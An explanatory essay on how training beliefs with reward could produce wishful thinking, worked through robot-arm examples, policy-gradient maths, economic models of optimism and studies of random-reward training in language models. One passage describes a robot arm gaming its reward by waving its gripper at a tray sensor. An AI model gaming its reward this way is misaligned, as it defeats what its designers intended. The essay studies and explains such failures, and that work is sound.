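# Wishful thinking as the predicted failure of reward-trained belief

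## Predicting reward and being rewarded for a belief

Wishful thinking means holding a belief because it is pleasant or brings reward, not because evidence supports it. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied it in people, but reinforcement learning can describe the same failure in any system that learns, with or without feelings. In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a person or a program) acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes in ways that bring it more reward. This is a sensible way to train actions, but if the same procedure also trained the agent's beliefs, a belief that brought reward would grow stronger whether or not it was true. The agent's estimate of its own future reward is an obvious candidate for this kind of error.

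A robot arm tries to lift a slippery part out of a bin, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. Success brings a reward of 1 and failure brings 0, so the average reward per attempt is 0.2. Over a longer period, the return measures reward as the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard formula as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the arm must make two movements before it can attempt the lift, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162.

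The arm's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do, possibly with some randomness. Suppose the bin also holds a part that is easy to grip but brings a reward of only 0.3. The arm has a value estimate for each part, which is the return it expects to get, and its policy is to choose the part with the higher estimate. As long as its estimate for the slippery part stays below 0.3, it chooses correctly. If that estimate has risen to 0.8, the arm chooses the slippery part and loses 0.1 per attempt on average. Many agents also have a world model, which represents their surroundings, such as where the part lies, and predicts what will happen, such as how the part will slide when the gripper closes. Value estimates and world models both count as beliefs here, since both can be right or wrong about something outside themselves.

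### Two ways to change an estimate

Predictive training changes an estimate so that it comes closer to what the agent then observed. Write v for the value estimate and G for the return that followed:

v ← v + α(G − v)

The learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate. With α = 0.1 and v = 0.5, a success moves v to 0.55 and a failure moves it to 0.45. Failures are four times as common, so the average change is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5), or −0.03. The average change is zero only at v = 0.2. With a fixed α, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.2, typically by about 0.09. If α shrinks as one over the number of attempts, v is the average of the outcomes so far and settles at 0.2.

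An agent can update its value estimates before it has received the whole return. It uses the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of the new position, minus the estimate of the old one. Say the arm is one movement away from the slippery part and values that position at 0.10. It moves, gets no reward, and arrives at a position it values at 0.20. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.08, and the estimate for the earlier position rises by α times that amount. Because the target now includes another estimate, a mistake in one position's value can spread to earlier positions, though the estimates at the end of the chain still depend directly on observed rewards.

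Reward training works on a different quantity. It treats the estimate as something the agent does, like a movement, and makes it more likely when reward follows. Let p(v) be the probability that the agent produces the estimate v in this situation. Let R, on a scale from 0 to 1, be the reward that arrives within the credit window, the stretch of time in which rewards count for or against an output. A simple version of the rule is then:

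p(v) ← p(v) + αR(1 − p(v))

The probabilities of the other candidate estimates shrink in proportion so that the total stays 1. The table compares the two rules for an arm with α = 0.1. In the reward-training column, the arm has only two candidate estimates, 0.2 and 0.8, and initially produces each half the time.

| Estimate and outcome | Predictive training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, success | estimate moves to 0.28 | probability of 0.2 rises from 0.50 to 0.55 |
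| 0.2, failure | estimate moves to 0.18 | no change |
| 0.8, success | estimate moves to 0.82 | probability of 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.8, failure | estimate moves to 0.72 | no change |

Under predictive training the size of each step depends on the gap between estimate and outcome, so a success barely moves the high estimate and a failure moves it a lot. Under reward training a success strengthens whichever estimate the arm happened to have produced. Nothing in the second rule compares v with G. If the arm attempts the lift regardless of its estimate, both candidates earn the same reward on average and the rule has no tendency to prefer the correct one. Left to run, it eventually settles on one of the two for good, and in half of all runs that one is 0.8. (A steady push upward needs something more, namely reward that grows with the estimate.)

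In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, compares the two signals to a teacher's comments on an essay. A student who is told only that the essay was bad has to guess what to change, but would know if the teacher also said it needed shorter paragraphs.

Reward appears in both rules, which makes it easy to confuse training a system to predict reward with rewarding the system for its predictions. In predictive training, the estimate v is about reward, as a weather forecast is about rain. A large reward raises v because it is evidence that rewards in this situation are large. A run of failures lowers v, and the agent is not penalized for the lower estimate. A system can therefore be trained entirely on predicting reward without being pushed toward optimistic estimates.

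Many systems use both kinds of training but keep them separate. In actor-critic methods, a "critic" learns value estimates from prediction errors, while an "actor", the policy, changes according to how well things turned out. Byrnes describes the brain in roughly these terms in *Valence & Beliefs*, a later post, with a world model that learns by predicting the next sensory input. A reader called Gabriel, who reports having trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, made the same distinction in a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gabriel, the learning parts of the brain map both good and bad value, and the acting parts then move toward higher value. Gabriel points out that people remember terrible events very well, which would be strange if the unpleasantness of a memory worked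 as a punishment for having it.

### What counts as wishful thinking

Byrnes defines wishful thinking as believing something because it would be nice if it were true. He gives the example of a person who keeps opening a wallet, each time expecting to find it full of cash. For a program, reward takes the place of niceness, so a belief is wishful if the program holds it because reward followed it and the evidence alone would not have produced it. The content of a belief therefore doesn't show whether it is wishful. A wishful belief can be true by luck, or even gloomy if gloom brings reward. Byrnes mentions small children who make a great show of being unable to do something easy because they want the adult's request to look unreasonable.

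An experiment could, at least in principle, identify wishful thinking by holding the evidence fixed and varying what the believer stands to gain. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes one such study, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *Real self-deception* (1997). Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read the same article, which alleged that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the alleged link significantly less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. In a study where the reported hazards were modest, women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the objection that heavy consumers were less convinced because they had extra evidence, having drunk a lot of coffee without falling ill.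 Their doubt seems to have depended on the size of the threat.

Honest error has a different cause. An arm that succeeds in three of its first six attempts, which happens about 8 percent of the time, has good reason to estimate its chances at 0.5. The estimate is wrong, and the next hundred attempts will show that. Other errors are harder to correct but also have nothing to do with desire. People tend to think that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because it is easier to recall words by their first letter. Mele calls such biases "cold" or unmotivated. He adds that motivation can trigger the same mechanisms, for instance by making welcome facts more vivid, so a single belief may have both kinds of cause.

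Programmers sometimes inflate initial value estimates on purpose, as an easy way to make an agent explore. If every estimate starts at 1, an agent that always picks the highest will try one option after another as each gives less reward than estimated. This optimism comes from the designer, and predictive training removes it. With α = 0.1, the arm's estimate falls from 1 to an average of about 0.30 after twenty attempts and 0.21 after forty.

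The upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates is harder to tell apart from wishful thinking. Suppose the arm tries each of ten slippery parts five times, and each part has a true success rate of 0.2. Every part's average is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the ten is about 0.49 on average, because it belongs to the part whose trials happened to go best. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, takes this kind of maximum in its updates, since its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value.

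*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how large this overestimation can get, using a simulated roulette table. The player had 170 ways to bet a dollar, nearly all of which lost about 5 cents on average, and could also walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of learning rates lowered that to around $9.60, still far above the true value. Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience, and uses one to choose the best-looking action and the other to value it. On the roulette table, its estimates got much closer to the true values much sooner, though in general the method can underestimate.

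The roulette program's updates moved its estimates toward a target, as predictive training does, but the target was too high. The program therefore overvalued its bets without being rewarded for doing so. This looks enough like wishful thinking to make real wishful thinking harder to identify. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms. Inflated value estimates in a trained system are therefore weak evidence of wishful thinking until someone has ruled out the maximum as their cause, for example by checking whether the inflation persists when separate data are used to choose actions and to value them.

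Tampering with the reward signal is different again. Suppose a sensor in the output tray counts the parts that arrive, and the arm learns to wave its gripper in front of the sensor. The reward goes up, and the value estimate correctly goes up with it, since the arm expects a reward of 1 per wave and gets it. The reward no longer matches what the designers wanted, but the arm believes nothing false, whereas wishful thinking is a mismatch between belief and the world.

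The distinction is clear here because the tray sensor supplies outside reward, which is fixed by events in the world regardless of what the arm believes. The reward would become belief-dependent if the sensor were replaced with the arm's own vision software, which judges from the camera image whether a part is in the tray. If training then made the software detect parts in an empty tray, the arm would acquire a false belief and a corrupted reward in one step, which would be both wishful thinking and tampering.

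### Where the idea comes from

The idea developed in blog posts, mostly about human minds. In May 2010 PhilGoetz, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* that people build chains of inference with the same machinery they use to plan backwards from a goal, so that believing is itself a kind of action. That September, Anna Salamon explained the idea in terms of reinforcement in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*. If a sign of success such as "I have status" brings reward, she wrote, habits of thought that favour that conclusion will get stronger, and people will learn to shut out information against it.

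Byrnes came to the problem from neuroscience. If looking at beautiful ocean scenes brings reward, and reward also trains the visual system, then that system would drift toward interpreting everything as a beautiful ocean scene. Byrnes concluded that the brain must train its low-level sensory processing by prediction instead. One commenter replied that this sounded like a broken implementation of reinforcement learning, and pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing program had learned to see well from the game score alone.

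The objection is a good one, and Byrnes responded by stating the condition more exactly. The Atari score comes from the game itself, so misperceiving the game cannot raise it. The failure requires a reward that depends partly on the world model's output, and training that changes the world model to increase that reward. His new example was a school report. A row of top grades feels good, but only the parts of the brain that have learned to read can recognize the grades. If reward also trained those parts, they could learn to read top grades into any report. Byrnes withdrew his ocean example, but the condition has held up better. He has since added a warning that he may no longer endorse everything in the post.

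Scott Alexander brought the idea to a larger audience in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), crediting a published dialogue between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. He divides the brain into regions that control behaviour, which reward improves, and regions that handle knowledge, which reward would ruin. He suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the behaviour regions partly handle novel matters such as taxes and politics. If reward could train a mind completely, the mind would come to believe that its taxes were done, and even if reward could train it only slightly, it might learn not to check whether they were.

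A commenter called Fox replied that reinforcement learning, done properly, favours accurate beliefs, because an agent that knows its real situation collects more reward in the end. Three other readers argued that the later harm from missing bad news outweighs the discomfort of noticing it. Alexander answered those three with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and misreading them would have no later consequences, yet the investor does not begin to see red arrows as green. Alexander takes this to show that later consequences cannot be what keeps the investor's vision accurate. That seems right, although he allows two other explanations. Reward may not affect the visual system at all, or it might shape vision only at the level of broad principles, so that miscolouring one arrow would disrupt too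 much else. These writers offer a mechanism and a rough idea of when it should operate, but no experiment.

When reward does train an agent's beliefs, and part of that reward depends on the beliefs themselves, the argument implies that those beliefs will fail in four ways. The agent's value estimates will rise above the returns it actually gets. It will stop recognising threats such as lions, because recognising a threat is bad news and lowers its reward. Its plans will depend on outcomes it has only imagined, because believing that a step will work is easier than finding one that does. Its estimates will also stop tracking actual outcomes, so that eventually a higher estimate no longer indicates a better prospect.

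## How rewarding an estimate pushes it upward

All four failures start with a belief that reward has pushed in the hopeful direction. For that push to be steady, four things have to be true:

1. Reward training changes the estimate.
2. Reward depends on the estimate, even when everything else stays the same.
3. Higher estimates bring more reward than lower ones.
4. Nothing else pulls the estimate back toward the truth.

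When all four conditions hold, the estimate rises to the top of its scale regardless of the evidence. Two of the conditions overlap slightly, because higher estimates can't bring more reward unless reward depends on the estimate. Listing them separately is still useful, since a reward that ignores beliefs has different effects from one that favours gloomy beliefs. Byrnes's condition in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* covers the first two of the four and doesn't specify whether higher or lower estimates bring more reward.

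Scott Alexander's Bitcoin investor never comes to see red arrows as green. This is not a counterexample, because each explanation that Alexander allowed in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* leaves one of the four conditions unmet: either reward does not train colour vision, or something other than later outcomes keeps it accurate.

Suppose the estimate affects reward but is trained only to predict it. Let the arm's reward be x + 0.1v, where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and v is the estimate of the arm's total reward. With a success rate of 0.2, v settles where it equals 0.2 + 0.1v, which is about 0.222. This is higher than the success rate, but it is correct, because the 0.1v bonus raises the arm's average reward per attempt to the same amount.

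### A rule for training beliefs by reward

The effects of dropping the other conditions are easiest to work out with the policy-gradient rule, also known in its basic form as REINFORCE. The rule changes each adjustable number in the agent, called a parameter, by

α × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output

The gradient measures how much a small change in the parameter would raise the log probability of the action the agent just took. A reward of 2 shifts the agent twice as far toward repeating that action as a reward of 1 does, and a reward of 0 does not shift it at all.

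The LessWrong essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains the rule with the example of a company that earned 100K in a quarter and doesn't know whether its chief executive deserves the credit. It pays the executive a fraction of the 100K anyway. The company will sometimes pay for bad decisions, but over many quarters these mistakes cancel out and good decisions earn more.

To apply the rule to a belief, let b be 1 if the arm believes that success is coming and 0 if it does not, and let θ be the probability that b is 1. The parameter is the log-odds of the belief, z = ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which is 0 when θ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when θ is 0.99. The gradient then works out as b − θ, and the rule becomes

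z ← z + αR(b − θ)

When reward follows a hopeful belief, the log-odds rise by αR(1 − θ). When it follows a doubtful one, they fall by αRθ.

### When reward ignores the belief

If the arm attempts the lift whichever belief it holds, R is 1 with probability 0.2 under either belief. With α = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, a reward raises the log-odds by 0.05 after hope and lowers them by 0.05 after doubt, and each happens in a tenth of all attempts. With θ = 0.9, reward follows hope nine times as often as it follows doubt, but it moves the log-odds only a ninth as far. The average change is always α times the average reward times the average of b − θ, which is zero because θ is the average of b. The arm would therefore have no tendency toward optimism even if a success brought 100 instead of 1.

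θ does wander in single runs, because chance decides which belief comes before the next success. With these numbers, in an arm that starts at 0.5, θ takes roughly 120,000 attempts on average to reach either 0.99 or 0.01, and it is equally likely to reach either one first.

Other versions of the rule wander much faster and can get stuck. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call an agent's behaviour "committal" when each update makes whatever it just did more likely, however bad it was. This happens when every reward is positive. Programmers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that below-average results make an action less likely. A baseline that is the same for every action leaves the average update unchanged, but it can change where individual runs end up. Chung and colleagues gave an agent two options worth 1 and 0 and used a baseline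 of −1, so that even the worthless option counted as a reward of 1. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant that does not slow down as the agent approaches certainty. Between 5 and 22 percent of runs ended on the worthless option, and the share rose with the step size.

The simpler rule p ← p + αR(1 − p) is of this natural kind. If a hopeful belief starts at a probability of 0.5 and is rewarded fifty times, the doubtful belief's probability falls to about 0.26 percent under this rule, compared with about 18 percent under the plain policy gradient. Because the probability shrinks exponentially rather than roughly as one over the number of repetitions, the doubtful belief may never come up again, whereas the plain version shrinks it slowly enough that it is sure to.

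In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) defined the committal rate, a formal measure of how quickly an agent commits to one option. They proved that the natural gradient has some chance of locking onto any option, whereas the plain gradient converges to the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that baselines may help more by making agents less committal than by reducing noise, the usual reason for using them.

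Mei and colleagues assume in their proofs that one option is best. When two beliefs earn exactly the same reward, the plain rule never settles, and the arm alternates between long spells of near-certainty in one belief or the other. A researcher who looked at a single arm during a hopeful spell could easily mistake this for wishful thinking. Training a hundred arms from the same starting point would reveal the mistake, because about as many would be in a doubtful spell as in a hopeful one.

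Researchers have run something close to this test on language models by rewarding their answers at random. In the first results, from *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. If random reward has no average effect, a gain of that size needs an explanation.

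Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the training algorithm could explain changes in performance under random reward. They trained a model from the same family with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with the two that follow the policy gradient or its natural variant faithfully. It changed a lot, in either direction, with PPO and GRPO, which are popular methods that add shortcuts. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another. They then tried a problem with two equally good options and no language model. Training with the plain policy gradient favored neither option, while GRPO drifted toward whichever option had been more likely at the start.

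One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far a single update can raise an output's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, an output with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with probability 0.05 can gain only 0.01. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the amplification of already common behaviour to this asymmetry. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping makes a model more confident and its outputs less varied under random reward, but they deny that this explains the better scores. They also found similar gains in other model families.

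These groups agree that a common training method can strengthen a system's existing leanings even when reward carries no information, which matters more for beliefs than their dispute about test scores. An arm that began at θ = 0.7 would probably become more hopeful under GRPO, making it look as if reward had taught it optimism, while one that began at 0.3 would become more doubtful. An experiment on wishful thinking should therefore include systems that start out pessimistic.

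### When the belief adds to the reward

The arm now also receives a bonus λ whenever it believes the lift will succeed, so its reward is x + λb. The bonus is an assumption here, and why a hopeful belief would earn anything before the outcome arrives is a separate question. The belief is only about whether the lift will succeed, which still happens one time in five. The table shows the four possible results of an attempt for θ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and λ = 1.

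| Belief and outcome | Probability | Reward | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful, success | 0.1 | 2 | +0.10 |
| Hopeful, failure | 0.4 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Doubtful, success | 0.1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Doubtful, failure | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The arm's most common error is to predict success and then fail, and this error raises its estimate of success. When it predicts failure and then fails, the prediction is correct but receives no reward. The average change in the estimate is +0.025 per attempt.

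The general formula takes one line. The successes cancel out as before, and the average of λb(b − θ) remains. This is λ(1 − θ) with probability θ and zero otherwise, so the average change in the log-odds is

αλθ(1 − θ)

The average change in the estimate is positive for every θ between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the true success rate, so the estimate for an arm that never succeeds rises at the same average rate as the estimate for one that always does.

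Mei and colleagues give a more general form of the same result. Under the exact policy gradient, the log-odds of any output change in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Hope earns 0.2 + λ on average and the arm as a whole earns 0.2 + λθ, so the difference is λ(1 − θ). They also prove that the plain rule converges to the best option, which is desirable when the options are actions. Here the rule converges to certainty of success, because that option earns the most reward.

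The push is strongest at θ = 0.5, where the arm produces both beliefs often and so can compare them most. If we treat the updates as a smooth process and set αλ = 0.1, θ takes about 1,080 updates to get from 0.5 to 0.99. An arm that starts with a 1 percent chance of hoping takes just as long to reach 0.5. Getting from 0.99 to 0.999 takes roughly another 9,000 updates, because by then the arm hardly ever doubts, which leaves few chances to compare the two beliefs. Over the whole period the arm succeeds in about 20 percent of its attempts.

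A smaller bonus mostly slows the climb. With α still at 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the bonus for hope is worth a tenth of a success, and the climb from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 10,800 updates. At λ = 0.01, chance begins to matter. A typical run then needs tens of thousands of attempts, but about 99 runs in 100 still reach 0.99 before they reach 0.01.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average, so the drift remains. A programmer could remove the drift by subtracting from each belief's reward what that belief earns on average. But this would also remove every other difference in average reward between the two beliefs, including any real advantage of holding the correct one, so the arm could then learn nothing from reward.

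The commenter who had raised the Atari program against Byrnes later argued that moving the reward inside the brain changes nothing. The commenter reasoned that a brain rewarded for a top grade will use that reward to get better at understanding school reports, since this helps it predict and obtain more such rewards, provided the internal rewards are reasonable approximations of the ideal ones. The disagreement seems to me to be about that condition. The commenter is right if the brain's reward depends on the actual grade. But if it depends on the brain's reading of the grade, misreading a lower grade as an A+ brings as much reward as a real A+, and λ is the part of the reward that the brain can get from such a misreading.

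Reward can also depend on a belief without favouring the hopeful one. If doubt earned the bonus instead, the arm would become pessimistic at the same speed. Reward also depends on belief when a language model trains without an answer key. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it agrees with the majority. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives the resulting drift exactly. With two possible answers, three samples and the plain policy gradient, the updates from groups that split two to one cancel out on average, so only unanimous groups move the model. If θ is the probability of one of the answers, the average push on its log-odds is θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1).

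This formula matches the one for the hopeful arm, except that the last factor changes sign at 0.5. An answer with a probability of 0.6 gets a push of +0.048, and one with a probability of 0.4 gets −0.048, so the model becomes more confident in whichever answer it already favored. An arm that trained its beliefs this way would become very confident regardless of the evidence, but as many arms would end up confident of failure as of success. Wishful thinking in the usual sense requires a reward that rises with the estimate.

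### When inaccuracy has a price

So far the arm has made the attempt regardless of what it believed. But an estimate usually matters because an agent acts on it, and the results of acting often correct the estimate less than one would expect.

Suppose the arm attempts the lift only when its estimate v is above 0.5, and it gets no bonus for a high estimate. An arm with an estimate of 0.51 and one with an estimate of 0.99 do the same thing and earn the same reward, so the policy gradient has no average direction between those two numbers, just as when reward ignored the belief altogether. If attempts carry no penalty, the correct estimate of 0.2 earns 0 because it keeps the arm from trying, while any estimate above 0.5 earns 0.2 on average. Reward training will then move the arm to a false estimate because the false estimate produces the better action. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.3,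 trying loses 0.1 on average and estimates below 0.5 do better, but 0.01 does as well as 0.2. In both versions, reward training teaches the arm the right decision but determines only which side of 0.5 the estimate falls on.

An arm that faces many different decisions has less freedom to hold a wrong estimate without losing reward. Suppose that each time, the arm can either attempt the lift or take an alternative of known value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that it attempts the lift whenever v is higher than that value. Any error in v causes some wrong choices, and the average loss is half the squared error, ½(v − p)², where p is the true success rate. Varied decisions with outside reward can therefore act like a penalty for inaccuracy.

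Designers can also impose such a penalty directly, as some do when they train language models to state their confidence. Let the reward be

x + λv − κ(v − x)²

The second term is again a bonus for hope, now proportional to the estimate, and κ sets how much inaccuracy costs. Since x is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average of (v − x)² is (v − p)² + p(1 − p). The last part is bad luck that no estimate can avoid. The average reward therefore changes with v at the rate λ − 2κ(v − p), and it is highest where this equals zero:

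v = p + λ/(2κ)

For p = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the estimate that gets the most reward is 0.3. An arm at 0.2 gets more reward by raising its estimate, and an arm at 0.8 gets more by lowering it, so the policy gradient moves both toward 0.3 on average. The table keeps p = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 and varies κ, the penalty for inaccuracy.

| κ | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
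| 0.0625 or less | 1.00 |

Any penalty for error makes accuracy matter, but no finite penalty makes the estimate with the highest reward exactly right, because the penalty is nearly flat close to the truth. An estimate that is too high by 0.01 loses only 0.0001κ to the penalty and gains 0.01λ from the bonus. A small enough overestimate therefore always increases the total reward.

The excess of λ/(2κ) also does not shrink with experience. An arm that overestimates its chances after a lucky start will correct the error with more attempts. But an arm whose estimate is 0.3 under these rewards is already at the value that training pushes it toward, so another million attempts will leave it there.

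How much harm this does depends on what the arm compares its estimate with. If every part in the bin gets the same excess, parts with success rates of 0.2 and 0.5 will have estimates of 0.3 and 0.6, and the arm will still choose the better one. But an estimate of 0.3 for the slippery part equals the easy part's certain reward of 0.3, so a slightly larger bonus or a slightly smaller penalty would lead the arm to make the worse choice.

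Predictive training can play the same role as the penalty. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander contrasted a mind that is "100% reinforceable" with one that is 5 percent reinforceable. One way to give these percentages a meaning is to let reward training make a share ρ of the updates to an estimate and predictive training make the rest, with the same learning rate. With a bonus of λv and no penalty, reward training raises the estimate by αλ on average, and predictive training lowers it by α(v − p). The two balance at

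v = p + λρ/(1 − ρ)

With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the estimate settles at about 0.205 when 5 percent of the updates come from reward and at 0.3 when half of them do. When the share is about 89 percent or higher, the estimate settles at 1, which means certain success.

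## How a hopeful belief earns reward before the outcome

The bonus λ for a hopeful belief has so far been an assumption. An arm whose reward comes only from the tray sensor gets no reward for optimism, but other agents could receive such a bonus in at least two ways. Looking forward to a good outcome may be rewarding in itself, as it often is for people. Or the agent may learn from its reward prediction errors, which turn positive when its own value estimate jumps, whatever the cause.

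### Pleasure in anticipation

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that people care about the future only because their beliefs about it affect how they feel now. If so, expecting good things makes a person feel better right away, whether or not those things happen. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) builds an economic model on this idea, in which the agent chooses a belief by weighing how good it feels against a penalty that grows as the belief moves away from the evidence.

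Take a single attempt at the slippery part, with success worth 1. Let p be the chance of success that the evidence supports and v the chance that the agent believes in. The agent chooses v to maximize

v − (1/τ) × [v ln(v/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the pleasure of anticipation. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when v = p. The number τ sets how easily the agent can distort its beliefs. The best choice is

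v = p e^τ / (p e^τ + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds of success by e^τ. With p = 0.2 and τ = 1, v is 0.544/1.344, or about 0.40. The agent believes that its chances are twice as good as they are. It gains about 0.20 in anticipation compared with an accurate belief and pays about 0.11 for the distortion, so it comes out ahead.

With τ = 2 the belief rises to 0.65 and with τ = 5 to 0.97. It never reaches 1, as it could under the squared penalty for inaccuracy if the bonus were large enough. The distortion is also largest for probabilities near the middle of the scale. At τ = 1, a chance of 0.38 becomes 0.62, while a chance of 0.01 becomes only 0.027 and a chance of zero stays at zero. Caplin and Leahy therefore expect wishful thinking mainly where people have little experience or the evidence is ambiguous, as in planning for retirement or valuing a house.

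The figure of 0.40 depends on the choice of cost. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a family of measures. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), the cost has a threshold, which leads the agent to ignore outcomes below a certain quantile. An agent that ignored the worst half of its possible outcomes would believe it had a 0.4 chance of success, about the same as before, but one that ignored the worst 80 percent would be certain of success. The direction of the bias is also open to dispute. Caplin and Leahy took their cost from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on agents who fear that their model of the world is wrong. The formula in that work is nearly the same, but one sign is reversed, so it produces pessimism. Caplin and Leahy accept that psychological evidence supports both kinds of agent.

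Whether the distorted belief leads to a bad decision depends on whether the agent counts the cost of distortion when it chooses. The arm can also pick the easy part, which brings a guaranteed reward of 0.3. An arm that only compares its estimates will prefer the slippery part once τ passes about 0.54. Caplin and Leahy's agent subtracts the cost of distortion before it compares. At τ = 1 the slippery part is worth 0.295 to this agent, so it takes the easy part, but at τ = 1.1 it would take the slippery one.

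Caplin and Leahy's own example is procrastination. A task costs 1 if the agent does it today. If the agent waits, it has an even chance of being free tomorrow, when the task will cost 0.5, or busy, in which case it will have to do the task later at a cost of 2. Waiting therefore costs 1.25 on average. At τ = 1 the agent believes it has an 82 percent chance of being free, so it expects a cost of 0.77 and waits. Including the cost of distorting the belief raises the total for waiting to 0.99, only slightly less than the cost of doing the task today. Caplin and Leahy cite experiments by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which people underestimated the time a task would take by more when they had an incentive to finish early, as one would expect if the payoff affected the belief.

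An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not detect any of this. According to *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), such an agent behaves exactly like one with accurate beliefs and a greater taste for risk. Caplin and Leahy suggest combining data on choices with data on beliefs to distinguish the two.

### Optimism that only bad decisions can limit

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) replaces the penalty for distorting beliefs with the consequences of acting on a false belief. In the model, beliefs maximize average well-being over time, including the pleasure of anticipation. With two periods, half of well-being comes from the outcome the agent expects and half from the outcome it actually gets on average.

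They argue that a little optimism nearly always brings a net gain because, as with the squared penalty, a small error barely lowers the average outcome. For example, when the arm chooses between the lift and alternatives worth anything from 0 to 1, believing its chance is 0.21 when it is really 0.2 lowers its average outcome by 0.00005 but raises its anticipated outcome by about 0.002.

One might still expect the damage to catch up before the belief gets very far from the truth. In this example it doesn't. When anticipation and outcome count equally, average well-being works out as ½(1 + pv), which keeps rising until the arm is certain of success. If anticipation has a smaller weight w, the best belief is

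v = p(1 − w)/(1 − 2w)

as long as this is below 1. For p = 0.2 and w = 0.25 it is 0.3, and at w = 0.44 or so it reaches certainty. Bad decisions can thus keep optimism in check, but only if the agent's actual results matter a good deal more to it than its expectations.

Brunnermeier and Parker apply the model to investors and find that they will buy an asset that loses money on average if, like a lottery ticket, it offers a small chance of a very large gain. They assume that the agent chooses its beliefs once, at the beginning of life, and afterwards updates them correctly. Caplin and Leahy object that the model needs this assumption because it makes one agent use true probabilities to choose its beliefs and false ones to choose its actions.

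Neither model explains how the agent comes to hold the favourable belief. Caplin and Leahy leave the mechanism open, and Brunnermeier and Parker describe it as hard-wired and subconscious. Reward training could be the mechanism, with the pleasure of anticipation acting as λ, but the pleasure would have to train the belief itself. If Byrnes is right that the brain's world model learns from prediction, the pleasure might change what people like to think about without directly changing what they believe.

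Later disappointment may also offset the pleasure. In *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, more optimism means more enjoyment beforehand but a greater risk of disappointment afterwards. *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (2013) similarly assumes that the agent feels a gain or loss when the outcome differs from what it anticipated. Suppose the arm enjoys v in advance and then feels d times the difference between the outcome and v. Its average total is v + d(p − v), so optimism raises the total when d is below 1 and lowers it when d is above 1. When d = 1, disappointment counts as much as anticipation, and the total is p whatever the arm believes.

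### Reward from prediction errors

An agent that learns from its prediction errors has something very close to d = 1 built in. In actor-critic methods, the critic's prediction errors train the actor. Suppose the actor's outputs include thoughts such as "the next grip will work", and the critic takes the current thought into account when it estimates the return. The estimate is 0, and then a hopeful thought raises it by 10. No reward has arrived, but with γ = 0.9 the prediction error is

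0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9

and training makes the hopeful thought more likely. If the agent drops the hope at the next step, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Because this comes one step later, it counts for 9, and the total is zero.

The agent may instead keep hoping. Each further step then has an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. That is a small loss compared with the initial 9, and over a credit window of n steps the net credit for the hope is

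9 × 0.9^(n−1)

| Steps in the credit window | Net credit for a hope that continues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

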